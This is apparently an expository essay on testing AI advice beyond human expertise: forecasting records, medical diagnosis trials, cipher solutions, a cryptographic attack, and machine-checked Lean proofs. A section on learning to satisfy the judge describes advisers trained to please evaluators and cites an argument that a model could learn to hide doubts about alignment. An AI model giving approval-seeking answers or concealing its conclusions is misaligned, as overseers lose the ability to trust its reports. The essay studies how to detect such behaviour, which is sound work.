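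On this definition, some questions that look purely theoretical have an answer key. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can test, partly because companies will want to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences. He considers philosophy and speculation about the future much harder, and notes that humans have a worse record in these areas. He plans to automate the testable research on AI safety first and use the results to help with the rest.

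The plan depends on how much of the useful research can be tested. Anthropic counts forecasting the risks of future AI systems among the parts of safety research that are hard to verify. It also counts detecting deception in models, because this requires accurate judgements about what a model believes and intends. A reliable detector of deception would be one of the most useful tools for judging philosophical advice, but if building one requires solving some of the conceptual problems first, the plan depends on some of the results it is meant to produce.

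The computer engineer Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He argues that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covers whether people must work out what makes philosophical reasoning good before they can trust AI systems on questions about the long-run future. It also covers whether such systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their technical skill.

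If philosophy draws mostly on the same skills as science, an AI system that becomes much better at one should also become better at the other. Companies have less reason to pay for skill in philosophy than in science, although that could change if philosophical mistakes began to delay other work. Philosophy may also have no single correct method. In that case, there may be no definite answer to whether an adviser has superhuman insight into it, and people would have to decide what else they want from the advice.

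### Learning to satisfy the judge

An adviser trained on checkable questions could learn to give the true answer or to give the answer that the judge will accept. Where judges reliably recognise the truth, both rules lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so a good record on checkable questions can't show which rule the adviser learned. The rules produce different answers only where the judge can't check them, so nobody would notice the difference.

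*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, by Wei Dai, describes a version of this problem specific to ethics. Developers train a system to align with humans, so training may suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should. The system might then reason well about physics and badly about morality. Or it might conclude that certainty about aligning with humans is unjustified and learn to hide that conclusion. Dai reports no experiment, so the argument doesn't show how far current training has either effect. But it gives a reason to expect a system's advice on ethics to be worse than its results in science would suggest.

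The worry is weaker if a model's statements about ethics come mostly from the text it learned from rather than from later rewards for pleasing a judge. Debate also makes it harder for a crowd-pleasing answer to succeed, because the opponent has an incentive to expose it. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, although these judges could rely on verified quotations.

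### Advice too good for the answer key

People could also reject an adviser because it has surpassed the experts who grade its answers. Manheim imagines a system that detects cancer on scans where no human can see it. If radiologists' judgments are treated as the correct answers, each such detection counts as a mistake, and the system's score falls as it improves. Checking which patients developed visible cancer a year later would show that the system was right, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would check. Treatment recommendations would be even harder to verify, because doctors would refuse to follow one that contradicted what they knew, and so nobody would find out that it was right.

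Sandwiching has the same limit when human experts supply the answer key, because it then tests only whether judges can recognise what experts already know. Some experiments avoid this by using keys that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a program can be checked by running tests on it, even if no human could have written it. Such keys can reveal superhuman ability, but only on questions whose answers can already be checked.

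### Testing the procedure when the answer is unknown

Someone who needs advice on an open question can still test the procedure they plan to use, for example by planting known errors. A government considering an AI system's fifty-year pension plan could insert false steps into copies of similar analyses it already trusts, mix the altered copies with unaltered ones, and see which its reviewers reject. If the reviewers missed one such error in ten, they would catch all of 30 planted errors only about 4% of the time, so a perfect result would be good evidence that they miss fewer than that. The unaltered copies show how often the reviewers reject sound work.

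This tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that people think to plant. Reviewers who notice every wrong total may still miss a false assumption about how voters will behave, and an adviser far more capable than its users could make mistakes that none of them would imagine.

Another way is to use questions that experts have already solved and withhold the answers. A researcher could give the judge and the adviser only the documents available when some past policy began, run the whole procedure, and compare the verdict with what happened over the following decades. However, the adviser's training data may include the outcome. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had been trained on their public-domain stories. Unpublished results and private archives are safer, but there are fewer of them.

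Users can run some tests without knowing the correct answer. They can have the adviser argue each side of the question to different judges. If 80% of the judges accept whichever side they hear, their agreement is not evidence of which side is right. Users can also add jargon or length to one side of a debate, as Liu and colleagues did, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, it is a poor guide. A verdict that stays the same may still be wrong, because a false view can be easier to defend than a true one.

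## Records of use: predictions and advice put to the test

The answers to many questions become known later. A forecast comes true or fails, a biopsy confirms a diagnosis or rules it out, and a proposed key to an old cipher produces readable text or doesn't. Someone who waits for the result doesn't have to follow the adviser's reasoning, and a persuasive adviser can't change the result. But lucky guesses also come true, so the person still has to judge how much evidence of insight a success provides.

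### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25.

Forecasters do best on this score by giving their real opinion. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

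q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance, but says 95% to sound authoritative, adds about 0.06 to their average score. The second term depends only on the event, and is largest when the event is as uncertain as a coin toss. Anyone can therefore get an excellent score by forecasting near-certain events, so a score means little unless it is compared with someone else's score on the same questions.

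### AI forecasters against human ones

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The clearest evidence comes from tournaments in which the forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The scores use Metaculus's own scoring rule, not the Brier score.

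| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots didn't help the AI side. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, probably because the weaker bots diluted the stronger ones.

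According to Metaculus's report on the spring tournament, the bot team and the professional team forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. They chose the ten bots from a field of 173 by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the shared ones. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with either a modest human lead or a small AI one.

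A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its organisers had earlier found the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, which Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates to about one year of AI progress. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

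The superforecasters last made forecasts for this comparison in 2024, on different questions, so the organisers have to adjust statistically for difficulty. *The copier line* counts only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets in the superforecasters' record, and these carry as much weight in the overall score as 521 questions generated from databases. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

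Good Judgment's other objection is that a system can score well on some ForecastBench questions by copying an accurate market price, which takes no insight. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a public forecast. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that models added close to nothing to the price, with no improvement as models grew. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models.

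Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. The system's notes showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates.

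An AI system that copies a market price still gives useful advice to someone who didn't know the price. But anyone who wants to know whether the system has discovered something should compare its forecasts with the best public ones, and a real discovery may improve on those only slightly. Suppose a market prices a large group of events at 90%, when half are certain and the other half have an 80% chance. Copying the market gives an average Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who could tell the two halves apart would have valuable information that isn't reflected in the market price, but would score only slightly better, at 0.08.

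### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose an adviser makes yes-or-no calls on events that are as likely as not, and someone wants to know whether the adviser is doing better than guessing. A common standard is that a guesser should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, and a skilled adviser an 80% chance. The number of calls required depends on how skilled the adviser is:

| Adviser's true accuracy | Calls needed |
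|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 90% | 8 |

The figure for 60% comes from a standard formula:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The gap between skill and chance is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of calls needed. By the same standard, it would take about 200 questions to recognise the forecaster who scored 0.08 where the market scored 0.09.

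An adviser with skill of that size is 16 times as likely to pass such a test as one who is guessing (80% versus 5%). Passing is much better evidence of skill than a reader's impression of an explanation, but if only one adviser in 100 has any skill, one who passes still has about a 14% chance of being skilled.

The calculation also assumes that each call succeeds or fails independently. Fifty forecasts that all depend on who wins one election are closer to one forecast than to fifty independent ones. By Kish's formula for correlated opinions, 150 calls whose successes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as nine independent calls.

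### Records that selection creates

A swindler can produce a perfect record with no skill. He writes to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and divides them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row.

Someone guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten predictions right, so the record looks like very strong evidence to the person who receives it. But the scheme was certain to give one person a perfect record whatever the share price did, and the eleventh prediction is as likely to be wrong as right.

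A misleading track record can arise without anyone intending to deceive. If 1,024 developers each build a forecasting system that guesses at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one system gets its first ten yes-or-no calls right. Its developer may sincerely believe in it, and is the one most likely to talk about it. A single developer who tests 1,024 versions of a prompt on the same ten past events and keeps the best one has the same problem.

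Reports of AI systems making fortunes are hard to interpret because people whose systems lost money have little reason to come forward. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder at a prediction-market conference who says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Alexander believes him. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by some number is at most one divided by that number, so luck alone would produce a gain this large at most once in about 57,000 attempts. The gain would be impressive if the founder had announced the attempt beforehand, but it is less so if tens of thousands of people have tried something similar. A list of all the system's bets would help, because a thousand modest wins are much harder to get by luck than a few enormous ones.

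Others report success in open contests, where the losers are visible too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

To avoid selection bias, evaluators can choose the adviser first and test it afterwards, as Metaculus did with its team of bots. A recipient of the swindler's letters could do the same by ignoring the ten predictions that persuaded him and counting only those that follow.

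### Diagnosing patients step by step

In medicine, researchers can test an AI's diagnoses without waiting, because hospitals have many past cases in which doctors eventually found out what was wrong. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that had to diagnose such cases without being given all the information at once.

*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and physical examination. It then chooses tests and uses the results to revise its working diagnosis, ordering more tests as needed. Earlier systems usually received all the findings at once, and researchers often compared these systems with doctors on multiple-choice questions. The new design is considerably closer to practice because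 choosing what to find out is a large part of a doctor's work.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with books and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians were right 47% of the time. A version designed to order cheaper tests was right on 81% of the complex cases.

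Luck can't explain these results, because with 304 cases, chance would shift a score of 83% by only about four points in either direction. If a generalist and MAI-DxO disagreed about an equally puzzling illness, the patient would have good reason to take the system seriously. If one of the two was right and they made mistakes independently, the odds would be about 9 to 1 that the system was right.

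The results from the simulated cases may not apply to that patient. The physicians in the study were generalists working alone, and a hospital would refer many of these cases to specialists. Journals also publish cases because they are unusual and somebody solved them. Few involve a patient who turned out to have nothing seriously wrong, so the complex cases provide little evidence of how often the system would send a healthy person for worrying tests. The simulation also didn't establish whether patients would have recovered sooner, since a correct diagnosis is only one part of treatment.

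### Solutions that chance could not produce

One correct forecast proves little, so evidence from forecasts builds up slowly, but some answers are so specific that a single success is enough. A deciphered message is the best-understood example, because Claude Shannon worked out in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) how long a message has to be before a readable solution is unlikely to be an accident.

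In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for one other letter. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is roughly 2⁸⁸, so choosing a key takes about 88 bits, or 88 yes-or-no choices.

If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each letter of a message would carry about 4.7 bits of information. English letters carry about 1.5 bits because spelling, grammar and sense make them partly predictable. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the language's *redundancy*. A random string of n letters has about one chance in 2^(3.2n) of being readable English, so the probability falls quickly as the string gets longer.

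Trying all 2⁸⁸ keys on a message of n letters should therefore produce about 2^(88 − 3.2n) readable texts by accident. This number falls to one when

n = 88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28

Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*. A cipher of ten letters has many readable solutions, and nobody can tell which is right. With 40 letters, the expected number of accidental solutions is about one trillionth. The calculation is approximate because the wrong keys don't produce perfectly random strings, but a few more words remove any doubt about the exact threshold.

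In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. A reader who knows nothing about codebreaking can check such a solution if they have the key as well as the text, by replacing the symbols one by one and seeing whether the same letter comes out.

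The key matters because a language model can't make up a short, fixed key that happens to turn several hundred existing symbols into sensible prose. It could easily make up a believable letter to a Napoleonic general without deciphering anything, and adding historical detail wouldn't make that letter more likely to be right.

Historical ciphers are often more complicated than simple substitution, and a more complicated key takes a longer message to pin down. If a cipher has 100 different symbols, each of which might stand for any letter, specifying the key takes about 470 bits and the unicity distance is about 147 letters.

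False decipherments usually fail because the solver has too many choices. If the solver's rules allow any of ten letters at each position, depending on what seems to fit, this gives the solver about 3.3 bits of freedom per letter, slightly more than the 3.2 bits of redundancy. The solver can then find readable text in almost any message. A longer message doesn't help, because each new letter brings a new choice, so the unicity distance is infinite.

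The philosopher William Newbold worked in roughly this way on the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script. In 1921 he announced that the medieval friar Roger Bacon had written it and recorded astronomical discoveries centuries ahead of their time. Newbold read tiny marks in the pen strokes as shorthand, then rearranged the resulting letters until they made sense. In 1931 John Manly showed that the marks were cracks in the ink and that the rearranging could produce many different messages. Newbold was a respected scholar and apparently sincere.

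The same reasoning applies outside codebreaking. An AI system that explains the last twenty recessions with one formula has achieved little if the formula has twenty adjustable numbers. A person can count the choices an adviser made to reach an answer, or ask the adviser to commit to a rule and then test it on something the adviser hasn't seen. For a cipher, the second test means working out the key from the first half of a letter and using it to read the second half.

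### An attack that experts accepted within a day

A discovery by an Anthropic model in July 2026 also came with a way to test it. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which made it a candidate for a US standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

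A key's strength is measured as an exponent, so halving it makes the key far more than twice as easy to break. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the exponent reduces this to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Experts can test a model's attack on a digital signature scheme without knowing how the model thought of it, by running it on keys that are small enough to break. If the attack recovers a secret key, that key will produce signatures that the public checking procedure accepts. The experts can also measure how fast the work grows as the keys get longer. Extending the result to full-size keys still takes mathematical judgement, which a layperson would have to leave to the experts.

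A layperson could still judge the attack by how the experts reacted. HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in it, and they withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September. Goldman advised novices to consider experts' interests, and an expert who concedes a point against their own interest is especially credible.

The two years of review before the attack were much weaker evidence than the attack itself, because reviewers who fail to break a scheme may have missed something, as these reviewers had.

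### Carrying out research ideas

Most advice can't be checked by trying a key or looking up a published answer. Testing it means following it, which may take months, so people usually judge it first by reading it. Two experiments on research ideas measured how reliable that first judgement is.

In the first experiment, specialists in language technology rated research ideas without knowing who had written them, and judged those from an AI system more novel than those from human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each was randomly assigned an idea from either an expert or the AI system, spent more than 100 hours on the project, and wrote a short paper about the results. Other specialists reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

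The scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost the lead they had held on paper, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

The reviewers in the first experiment were experts who had the complete proposals. They could judge whether an idea was unusual and well described, but they couldn't see what would happen when somebody tried it. A proposal can cover the hard part with a phrase such as "train the model to detect errors", and the difficulty appears only when a researcher tries to do it.

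The final comparison covered 43 projects, too few to show that the human ideas were better. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. The fall in scores is more likely to hold up, because it concerns a weakness in the reviewers' method. Tuning an AI system to produce proposals that reviewers like could make the fall larger, just as training on approval can make wrong answers more likely to pass.

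The final scores were still human opinions, since reviewers rated the papers. But the reviewers now had results, which no author could supply by writing well. Carrying out the ideas took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work. People who can't do that for every idea can still carry out a small random sample to learn how reliable their first ratings are.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

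An adviser's insight might also be visible in what people can do after studying it. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the program that human players didn't have, and to teach them to four grandmasters.

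The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it preferred from weaker alternatives. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They trained a weaker version of the program on example positions that featured the concept. They kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.
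2. **Novelty.** They compared the concept with patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

The grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, studied examples that showed AlphaZero's preferred play, and chose moves in new positions that featured the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples than before.

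The new positions are the important part of the design, because a player who had only memorised the examples would do no better on them. Neither would a player who only felt they had understood, like the readers in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues. An empty lesson contains nothing to apply, so it should fail this test.

Even so, the experiment had only four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary positions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The test also counted AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, which is reasonable in chess because the program's victories show that its moves are good. But if an AI financial adviser taught clients to predict its recommendations, their success would show only that they had learned its habits.

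People taking advice in other fields could use the same test and check their answers against real outcomes. A farmer might ask an AI system how it recognises crop disease early, study its examples, then inspect fields the system hasn't seen and wait for the laboratory results. If the farmer becomes more accurate than a neighbour who spent the same time on an ordinary manual, the lesson taught something useful. If not, the system may still be right, because some knowledge may be too complicated to teach. For example, many strong chess moves have no explanation that a human player could reuse.

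### Late, single and costly results

All these tests need a result that arrives in time to be useful. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. A good record on such questions is weak support for a forecast about 2060. Some skills that win short-term contests, such as finding the latest news quickly, help little with forecasts decades ahead.

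Some predictions can also be tested only once. Suppose that one adviser gives a merger a 90% chance of success, another gives it 60%, and it succeeds. The result favours the first adviser by a ratio of only 90 to 60, or 1.5. If they disagreed in the same way about ten mergers and nine succeeded, the ratio would be 1.5⁹ ÷ 4, or about 10. We divide by 4 because the second adviser gave the failed merger a 40% chance of failure and the first gave it only 10%. Few companies make ten similar mergers, so few can compare advisers this way.

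A problem can improve after someone follows advice even if the advice did nothing. People often ask for help when a problem is at its worst, and many problems then improve on their own. If 70% of patients with some illness recover within a week whatever they do, recovery after taking an AI system's remedy has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. A comparison group solves this. For example, a chain of shops can test an AI system's pricing plan by using it in a randomly chosen half of its branches and seeing whether they do better than the rest.

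Such a trial shows whether the advice works, but the adviser's explanation may still be wrong, as it was for many of the compiler changes that Chacón Sartori measured. Testing the explanation requires a separate experiment. If the system claims that its pricing plan works because customers dislike prices ending in 99, the shops can change only those endings. If sales don't change, the explanation is wrong, even if the plan as a whole raises profits.

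The most serious limit is that bad advice can do harm before the result is known. Starting with a small trial reduces the harm, but it can easily miss a rare danger. If 100 patients take a new treatment and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since that rate would produce no reactions in 100 patients about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 patients.

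Sometimes people can record an AI's advice without acting on it. In Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital, patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, and researchers will compare the two assessments. The comparison can reveal many of the system's mistakes before anyone relies on it. But if only the system diagnoses a patient correctly, researchers can't learn what would have happened to that patient unless a doctor follows its advice or the illness later becomes obvious.

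## Records of use: computer-checked proofs that no one has read

Mathematicians can test a result without waiting for events, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People who rely on the result don't have to read the proof. In 2026 AI systems began writing formal proofs far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians have had to decide what to make of results that nobody understands.

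### How a proof assistant works

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, if the list contains A and "A implies B", the author may add B. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) reports knowing of no mathematician who ever tried to publish a proof in this form. Published proofs skip most of the steps and rely on expert readers to fill them in.

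Proof assistants make it practical to write out all the steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how this works in Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians:

1. The author writes the *formal statement*, which is the theorem in Lean's language. A very simple one is: if a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c ≤ d, then a ≤ d.
2. The author writes the proof as a series of instructions. Here the first instruction combines a ≤ b with b ≤ c to get a ≤ c, and the second combines that with c ≤ d.
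3. Lean expands the instructions into a *proof term*, which spells out the whole derivation.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof term against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects it if any step breaks them.

The first three steps can all go wrong without a false theorem being accepted. An AI system might find a proof by trial and error, or describe its argument wrongly, but the kernel should still accept only valid steps. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of a large number. Authors can leave gaps by adding an axiom or by writing "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the missing part. But Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to find if someone looks.

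Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library that people have written and reviewed. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took people about 20 work-years. AI systems have since made formal proofs much faster to write, and often much longer:

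| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | about 500,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | AI (2026) | about 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI, in 11 days (2026) | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | AI, with one mathematician (2026) | 17 million |

People had already proved the first three theorems on paper. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in any form.

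### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. If true, it would set the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

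On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with no paper. The files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge wrote that the argument adapts a method for proving a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems, and he credited Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

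He first said that a prose version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need more than three years to finish it.

A cautious outsider had good reasons to doubt the proof. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong. The author could not explain this one from end to end, and his employer's shares had started trading the day before. But nobody had to take his word for it, because anyone with a large enough computer could run the check.

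### The four criteria

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which lists four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge's proof met all four criteria, and said they had "full confidence" in it.

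The first criterion is that the formal statement is correct. This rules out a valid proof of some other, possibly trivial, claim. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and Alpöge's theorem used it. In ordinary notation it reads:

If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere. The definition was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to make this proof easier.

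The second criterion is that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all the files without errors. This rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects, but not gaps marked "sorry", which still compile, so people also have to look at the list of assumptions. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same result. Even compiling can be hard with proofs of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

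The third criterion is that the code proves the statement it appears to prove. An author could change the meaning of a term somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" proved something easier. To rule this out, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

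The fourth criterion is that the proof is valid, meaning here that it doesn't rely on a fault in Lean. The communities exported the proof as inert data, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, and ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, ordinary assumptions of modern mathematics. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process one kind of definition in the proof, but no checker rejected the proof.

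Only the first criterion requires mathematical judgement. For the Riemann hypothesis, this meant reading one short statement and the definitions behind it, and computers did the rest. Checking a proof by reading it takes far longer, and readers can still miss errors. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

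### Errors in the formal statement

In other cases, Lean has accepted a proof that doesn't support what people take it to support. Buzzard gives a short example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. An author might write this in Lean as:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

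This statement looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed.

This slip couldn't have produced a false pass, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author tried to exclude zero but accidentally excluded every number. The theorem would then cover no numbers, and any claim about all the members of an empty collection is automatically true. Lean would accept a proof of a few words, and its kernel couldn't detect the problem because the proof would be valid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a real case in the kinetic theory of gases, where human reviewers noticed that a formal statement held only trivially.

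Short statements are easy for an expert to check, but some theorems need thousands of lines of definitions before anyone can state them. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

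He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too loose. If one of the definitions covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still go through.

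Mathematicians had trouble with definitions long before computers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2, so a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians argued for another hundred years before they had one. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that formal statements of interesting theorems will never be free of such problems, and that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are counterexamples to the first claim. But both use concepts that mathematicians had long worked to make precise, and a theorem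 in a newer field may not have that advantage.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

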